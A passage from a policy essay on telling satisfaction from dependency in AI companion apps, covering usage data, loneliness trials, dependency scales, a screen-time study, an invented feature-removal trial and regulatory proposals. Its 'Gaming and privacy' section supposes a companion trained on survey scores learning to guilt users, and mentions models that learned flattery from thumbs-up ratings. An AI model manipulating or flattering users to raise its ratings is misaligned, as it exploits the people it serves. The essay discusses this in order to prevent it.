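Heavy emotional use is concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotional use, such as affection or requests for emotional support. They then studied about 6,000 unusually heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed a given sign. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

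In the trial, too, most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required 140 minutes in total, while a few used it far more. The heaviest users had significant falls in socialising and rises in emotional dependence and problematic use. Among the top tenth of users by time spent, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic.

Most of the heavy voice users the researchers tracked showed little change in emotional use over time. A small group showed more signs of it as the weeks passed and another showed fewer, but the researchers could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused these changes.

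OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate figures for users and messages:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
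| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Later papers sometimes confuse the two columns. Fraser and colleagues describe the 0.15% for suicidal intent as a share of interactions, but OpenAI was counting users. Their estimate of more than a million such conversations a week still holds, since each of those users had at least one. By the attachment figure, about 1.2 million of the same 800 million weekly users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people may be in both groups.

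OpenAI's weekly figure for emotional attachment is the closest thing to a public estimate of dependency on ChatGPT. The company says it looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But it sees only what people write, so it would miss someone who loses sleep every night without mentioning it. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people stay attached for months.

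Rare conditions are hard to count accurately. If 1,000 of a million users are dependent, a detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. The clinicians it consulted agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

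OpenAI also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. This figure measures ChatGPT's replies and does not show that users became less dependent.

Many more people use AI for company than show signs of attachment to it. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general assistants such as ChatGPT.

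Time spent using AI is a poor substitute for asking people about their dependence on it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of AI dependence did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time.

### Evidence that companions help

AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot on seven days and rate their loneliness before and after each session. Ratings averaged 36.6 before a session and fell by about 7.6 points by the end. Participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

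Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because participants felt cared for by the daily check-ins. The study is therefore good evidence of short-term relief but weaker evidence of lasting change. Its results are compatible with the student trial, in which the chatbot improved students' mood but not their loneliness two weeks later.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a longer trial of an AI programme designed to support mental health. After six weeks, participants with the programme had more positive emotions than the control group, by a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among those with the programme. A company cannot assume that a companion designed for romance or entertainment would have the same effects.

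Older people may benefit as well. Nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot programme, which reported a decline in loneliness, according to Fortune (2026). Such a decline is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because loneliness also fell in De Freitas's control group.

Users' accounts are often positive. Fraser and colleagues report that many people value companions because they are reliable and affirming, and because confiding in them carries no social risk. Among Character.AI users still chatting after a year, 42% described a supportive companion and fewer than 4% described a romantic or intimate partner. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using the app, which suggests that many people can leave.

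A companion user may feel both helped and sad. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes participants who turned to a companion for reassurance and came to expect its affection. One was disappointed when the companion stopped sending poems and flowers. Another was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Her sadness may have come more from her life than from the product, and the companion may still have been the best support she had that evening.

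### Children and teenagers

The trials described above mostly involved adults, including university students, so they cannot show how a companion affects a 14-year-old. Few trials have involved children, and an ethics committee would probably hesitate to let researchers assign teenagers to a product suspected of causing dependency.

Surveys mainly show that AI companion use is common. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Neither figure measures whether the companions helped or harmed the teenagers.

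The argument for special rules therefore relies heavily on child development. Fraser and colleagues argue that young people may be highly impressionable, and that long exposure to artificial intimacy may impair their ability to form relationships. This is plausible because teenagers are still learning to handle disagreement and rejection, and AI companions rarely disagree with users or reject them. But such harm could take years to appear, far longer than any of the trials lasted.

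Besides the individual deaths that moved legislators, the studies of adults add some indirect support, which is stronger for some rules than for others.

| Rule for children | Most relevant evidence from adults | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No claims of feelings or a special relationship | Warm versions increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Average emotional and social health did not change |
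| No flattery | Flattering AI lowered satisfaction with other people in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues | The harm was mild |
| Limits on memory | Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend | It had little other effect |
| Limits on daily use | The heaviest users did worst in the MIT and OpenAI trial | Participants chose their own hours, so loneliness may have come first |

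Legislators can reasonably act without waiting for trials involving children, because a child who becomes dependent may be harmed long before researchers can prove the cause. This argument is strongest for rules that take little away from children, such as a ban on pleading or excessive flattery by companions. It is weaker for the GUARD Act's complete ban on companions for minors, which would also remove whatever comfort an isolated teenager gets from one.

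## Judging whether engagement reflects satisfaction or dependency

Most published trials examine chatbots in general, but a reviewer has to judge one app. The reviewer usually starts with a usage log and can't distinguish satisfaction from dependency using that log alone.

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man who spent about two hours a day role-playing with ChatGPT, where he had created five virtual lovers based on the same idol. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and drop the love themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. Two hours a day is not unusual in itself. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of 1,081 Chinese students surveyed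 used conversational AI for longer than that, often to look things up, write or translate.

### Why longer use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. An online platform can make the same mistake even if it only wants its users to be happy, because it observes what they do and not how much they benefit.

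Their mathematical model gives each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. They wrote it for feeds of posts or videos, but it can also describe a woman reading a companion's replies. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value to her of a reply while she still wants to talk.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each reply, that she still wants another.
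- *p* is the chance that a reply tempts her to continue on impulse, whether or not she wants to.

Her expected benefit and the expected length of a session are then

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

number of replies = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In both expressions, the first part covers the replies she wanted and the second covers those she reads after she has had enough. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

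The table compares four versions of a companion, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Version | q | p | Replies per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| More tempting | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 3 |
| More tempting still | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured only session length would rate the second and third versions equally, although one makes her better off than the original and the other makes her worse off. The fourth version has the longest sessions and gives her no net benefit. If the company made it any more tempting, she would quit. The company would see her use rise steadily and then stop without warning.

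Tempting features can still benefit users. If a warmer voice makes each reply more valuable as well as harder to resist, the user's benefit can rise at first and fall only when the temptation becomes too strong. A reviewer therefore needs to know how a feature affects both the value of the replies and the temptation to keep using the companion.

The model fits companions imperfectly. It treats replies as independent, but a companion's replies build on one another. It also leaves out habit, the tendency of today's use to increase tomorrow's. Still, it explains why a company with perfect records of how long people use its product could misjudge what they want.

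### Asking users about their own use

A company can learn what people prefer on reflection by asking them outside the chat, for example a week later, whether the time they spent with the companion that week was worth it. A thumbs-up during a chat is less useful because it may record only a moment's pleasure.

The survey answers are more useful when compared with session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if satisfaction rises with session length and then starts to fall, the product is probably both valuable and hard to stop using. The company should also survey people who have quit, because otherwise it could raise average satisfaction by driving its unhappiest users away.

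**The wish to use less** is a more direct measure. The company can ask people how long they would like to spend with the companion and compare this with the time they do spend. In the third version in the table, two of the seven replies are unwanted. A company should not aim only to minimise unwanted use, since people who never open the app have none.

Many people want to use their phones less, so a regulator needs a baseline for judging the percentage of a companion app's users who want to cut back. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a US survey in which about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change.

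Some people who say they want to use AI companions less may say so only out of embarrassment. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, asked 1,989 Americans about five uses of AI, and romance attracted the least interest. Participants believed others were more interested than they said they were themselves, and the gap was larger for less popular uses. The researchers take this as a sign that stigma leads people to understate their interest. Stigma could similarly lead a contented user to say she ought to cut down.

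Failed attempts to cut down are stronger evidence of dependency than a wish to cut down, because the person has tried and not succeeded. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a teenager who had deleted Character.AI "countless times" and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. A company could look for this pattern in its own records, but it would still have to ask people why they came back. Some of the teenagers in the study left because they found the app too censored and boring, and users like them might return after an update.

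How often people open an app may also be a better sign of dependency than how long they stay. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots. Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week, but session length did not differ significantly between the two groups. Only five of the 74 reported using AI for companionship, so the result may not apply to AI companions.

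### What dependency scales measure

A dependency scale is a questionnaire that turns several answers into one score. Vasiliu found at least seven for chatbots, all at an early stage of testing. Their items vary greatly in how closely they match dependency:

- The scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* asks whether people have tried to reduce their use but "never succeeded for long". This is very close to dependency.
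- *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) includes the statement "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Someone who agrees may be describing a benefit.
- *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes "I regard this AI as my emotional companion". Many satisfied users of a companion app would agree.
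- The scale that Zhang and colleagues gave to Character.AI users measures intensity of use, not dependency. It combines daily minutes with items such as whether users are proud to tell people about their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them.

To build a scale measuring dependence on conversational AI, Chen and colleagues interviewed 31 students who felt highly dependent on it and drafted 51 items. After testing these on 547 students, they kept 20 items in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. They then confirmed on another 687 students that the answers fell into the same groups and that the items within each group were consistent.

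This kind of validation shows that the items belong together, but it doesn't show that a high scorer has a disorder. Scores correlated at 0.51 with social media addiction scores but at only 0.30 with how long students used AI, which means that time accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores.

The four parts of the scale also differed in how they related to well-being. Among a further 892 students, those who reported more negative impact had somewhat lower well-being, but using AI to improve one's mood had no significant link with it. A reviewer should therefore ask for the separate scores, because the total counts using AI to improve one's mood as a sign of dependency.

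Vasiliu warns of a circular argument. Researchers often adapt items from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, then treat agreement with those items as evidence that chatbot addiction exists. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises it.

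The scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent, as the survey of young Americans found.

The scales also lack a threshold that a regulator could adopt. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-item scale with no clinical cut-off. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* uses the same scale and interprets its scores as a degree of reliance rather than as evidence of addiction.

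Vasiliu tentatively suggests looking for four signs together: loss of control, impaired daily life, reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions, and continued use despite known harm. Emotional reliance is common among contented users, so the other three should carry more weight. Although nobody knows which score on a scale covering these signs amounts to a disorder, a randomised trial can still use the scale to test whether scores fall when a company removes a feature.

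### How Allcott, Gentzkow and Song separated habit from self-control

People's behaviour can also show whether they want to use something less. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed a screen-time tracking app on their phones. They studied the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, with two treatments designed to separate two possible causes of overuse.

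The first treatment tested whether use was habit-forming. For three weeks, some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, because the earlier reduction had made it easier to keep their use down.

The second treatment tested for self-control problems by letting participants set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of participants set them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they could stop whenever they liked.

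The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. By this estimate, people would have chosen the other 69% even with perfect self-control. The effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

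The study supports the view that using a product doesn't prove people like it, and that being addicted to it doesn't prove it is bad for them. Habit is not necessarily harmful, because it can reflect learning or investment. The researchers also stress that people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it. They estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms provide benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

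The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so a limit hidden in a menu would probably achieve less. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), also found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so some who would benefit from a limit may never ask for one.

### What it would take to make someone stop

Economists also measure a product's value by how much people would need to be paid to give it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The estimated average price was $124.50, but the median was about $11, so a minority of users place a very high value on these tools.

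This measure cannot separate satisfaction from dependency. Someone might refuse $500 to give up AI for a month because it saves them days of work, or because they can't face being without their companion. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not account for digital addiction. It would be more informative to find that someone set a high price and also wanted a time limit, which would suggest that they value the product but use it more than they want to.

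### Applying the method to companions

A researcher could repeat both treatments with companion users. One group would be paid for each hour they cut from their use, another would be able to set limits, and a third would continue as before. The researcher would also need to measure use of other chatbots, because someone who reaches the limit on Replika may open ChatGPT.

Allcott and colleagues let some participants override their limits at once, made others wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and did not let the rest override them at all. For a companion, a short wait seems best because it gives an impulse time to fade without shutting out someone who really wants to talk. Crisis support should stay available throughout.

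Lasting effects would be harder to interpret for companions than for social media. If people still used a companion less six weeks after the payments ended, they might have broken a habit, or they might have found it less useful because it knew less about their recent lives. The researcher would have to ask them whether they missed it.

These treatments would estimate how much of people's use is unwanted, but wouldn't show which features cause it. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to spend more time on the app in future. To tell the two apart, a company has to remove the feature from some users' apps.

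### A trial of the example app

Suppose the company behind the example app randomly divides 10,000 adult users into two equal groups for 12 weeks. One group keeps the app as it is. The other gets a version with a neutral goodbye and no notifications. All the figures below are invented.

| Measure | Features kept | Features removed | Difference and 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | −15 ± 2 minutes |
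| Satisfaction a week later, from 0 to 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 ± 0.1 |
| Users who wish to use the app less | 30% | 22% | −8 ± 2 percentage points |
| Daily use among the heaviest 1% | 200 minutes | 185 minutes | −15 ± 20 minutes |

The margin of error depends on how much users differ and how many there are. If daily use has a standard deviation of 50 minutes, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 5,000 is

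√(50²/5,000 + 50²/5,000) = 1 minute.

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the true fall is probably between 13 and 17 minutes. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall.

The two features therefore account for a quarter of average use, but without them users were just as satisfied and fewer wished to cut down. The features were probably adding time that people did not value. That doesn't prove dependency, because someone may want to use an app less and manage it easily. To judge dependency, the company would also need to report failed attempts to cut down and effects on sleep and work.

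The result for the heaviest users is much less certain. The top 1% of each group is only 50 people, and the standard error becomes

√(50²/50 + 50²/50) = 10 minutes.

The same 15-minute fall could now reflect a true change of anything from a 35-minute fall to a 5-minute rise, which is too wide a range to tell whether the features affect heavy users. The uncertainty could be even greater, because heavy users may differ from one another more than ordinary users do.

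This is a serious weakness, since dependency is likely to be concentrated among heavy users. The company would need about 175 of them in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-minute fall. It could recruit extra heavy users without enlarging the rest of the trial. It should identify them by their use before the trial, because the features may affect who becomes a heavy user during it.

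The trial also can't show whether the goodbye message or the notifications caused the difference. Separating their effects would require four groups: one with both features, one with neither, one with only the goodbye message, and one with only the notifications.

A different result would favour the company. Suppose use again fell from 60 to 45 minutes, but satisfaction fell from 7.0 to 6.4 and the share wishing to use the app less stayed at 30%. Suppose most people who had lost notifications also turned them back on when the trial ended. The lost minutes would then appear to have been worthwhile. A man who lives alone may be glad to get a notification about how his interview went, and a regulator would have little reason to stop the app from sending it.

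### What a regulator could request

An authority with the power to require new tests could ask a companion company for the following:

1. **A plan written before the trial.** It should state the questions, the length of the trial and how large a difference would matter. The main measures should include satisfaction a week later, the wish to use less, failed attempts to cut down, and lost sleep.
2. **Feature-removal tests.** The company should remove notifications, emotional goodbyes, rewards and similar features separately where possible. If it trains its model on return visits or session length, it should also test a version trained without that signal.
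3. **Separate results for heavy users and children.** The company should recruit enough of them for a useful answer and report the margin of error.
4. **Results for everyone who started.** People who quit should stay in the analysis, and the company should ask them why they left.
5. **An optional time limit.** The company should offer one prominently and report how many people set it, how often they override it and whether they keep it.
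6. **Earlier tests of the same features.** These should include tests that the company stopped early or never published.
7. **Raw data for an independent auditor.** Each user's record should show the assigned group, age band, use before and during the trial, and survey answers. The auditor can then repeat the calculations.

The example app's company could start with the goodbye message and notifications, and leave memory until later, since memory has more obvious benefits for users.

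### Gaming and privacy

A company could manipulate almost any single measure. It could ask about satisfaction just after a pleasant chat, or end the trial before users tired of the product. A plan fixed in advance prevents both tactics. The company could also remove notifications while making the companion's replies clingier, which an auditor could detect by checking whether both trial groups use the same model.

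The company might start training the companion to produce good survey answers. The companion might then learn to make users feel guilty about giving a low score, much as other models have learned to flatter users when trained on thumbs-up ratings. The company should therefore not train the companion on survey answers. Behaviour such as setting a time limit or reinstalling a deleted app is harder to influence than an opinion.

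The trial described here requires only usage times and answers from people who agree to take part. The company doesn't have to scan intimate conversations for signs of dependency, which would raise the strongest privacy objection, and the auditor doesn't have to read any messages. Even so, answers about compulsive use are sensitive, and someone might recognise one of only 50 heavy users from an unusual pattern of activity. The auditor should therefore see the records only on a secure system, and the company should publish only group results.

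### Paternalism and attachment that users endorse

These tests rely on users' own judgement, which is one answer to adults who may reasonably ask why a regulator should care how they spend their time. Nobody sets a correct amount of use, and someone who happily talks to a companion for three hours counts as satisfied.

That answer is good but incomplete, because Kleinberg and colleagues treat considered preferences as the real ones, and a person can be too strict with herself and later be glad she gave in. Stigma can also distort people's answers. Ash and colleagues estimate that a free romantic companion provides a net benefit to consumers after correcting for this effect. These are good reasons to combine several measures, and to favor remedies such as an off switch or a neutral goodbye over removing the app.

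Fraser and colleagues argue that emotional engagement with a chatbot is not inherently pathological, and point out that people in long-distance relationships also form strong bonds through calls and written messages. A user is not dependent merely because she loves her companion, misses it when she travels and has no wish to change.

Satisfaction is hard to interpret when attachment has changed what a user wants. A woman who has gradually stopped seeing her friends may sincerely report that her AI companion is all she needs. Measuring only satisfaction would miss any harm, so researchers running a trial should also ask about sleep, work and time with other people. If those worsen only in the group that receives the emotional messages, the company should change the messages even if users like them. If they are the same in both groups, the regulator should not interfere with her choice.

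### Testing on children

With children, a test that removes a suspect feature from a product they already use is easier to defend than one that gives them the feature. Leaving the feature on for a comparison group is still uncomfortable. The company could instead remove it for every child in random order over eight weeks, and compare the children who have lost it with those who still have it.

Parents and children should both agree to take part, and someone independent should be able to stop the trial. The company would also have to obey the law where each child lives. From January 2027, it could not keep using emotional appeals on a comparison group of minors in New York, because the state bans such appeals.

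Children's answers should be treated more cautiously than adults'. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, so they may have little interest in limits. A 14-year-old who doesn't want to use a companion less could still be losing sleep because of it. A trial with children should therefore give more weight to sleep, schoolwork and time with friends.

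### Cost and the burden of proof

Randomly assigning users to two versions need not be expensive for a company that already runs A/B tests. Surveys, follow-up and an auditor cost more, and the added expense would matter to a company with seven employees. Such a company may also have too few heavy users for a clear answer, since an app with 10,000 users has only 100 people in its top 1%.

Small companies could share a standard questionnaire and run a joint trial of a common feature. A regulator could also let them skip the test if they remove the feature. They would lose little by removing a pleading goodbye, and this option would protect users better than exempting small companies altogether.

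The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. In the invented trial, heavy users' engagement fell by 15 minutes, plus or minus 20. On that data, the company wins if the regulator has to prove that the features raise their engagement, but loses if the company has to prove that they don't. A company that benefits from uncertainty also has a reason to run small trials.

The company should have to produce the evidence, since it controls the product and the data. But it shouldn't have to prove every feature safe, because proving that a companion never causes dependency is impossible, and demanding such proof would amount to a ban. The burden of proof should depend on how much users would lose if the regulator wrongly restricted a feature. Users lose very little if a companion says a neutral goodbye instead of making an emotional appeal when they try to leave, so the company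 should have to show that such appeals benefit them. Adults would lose more if a companion had no memory, so the regulator should have to show that memory causes harm before restricting their use of it.
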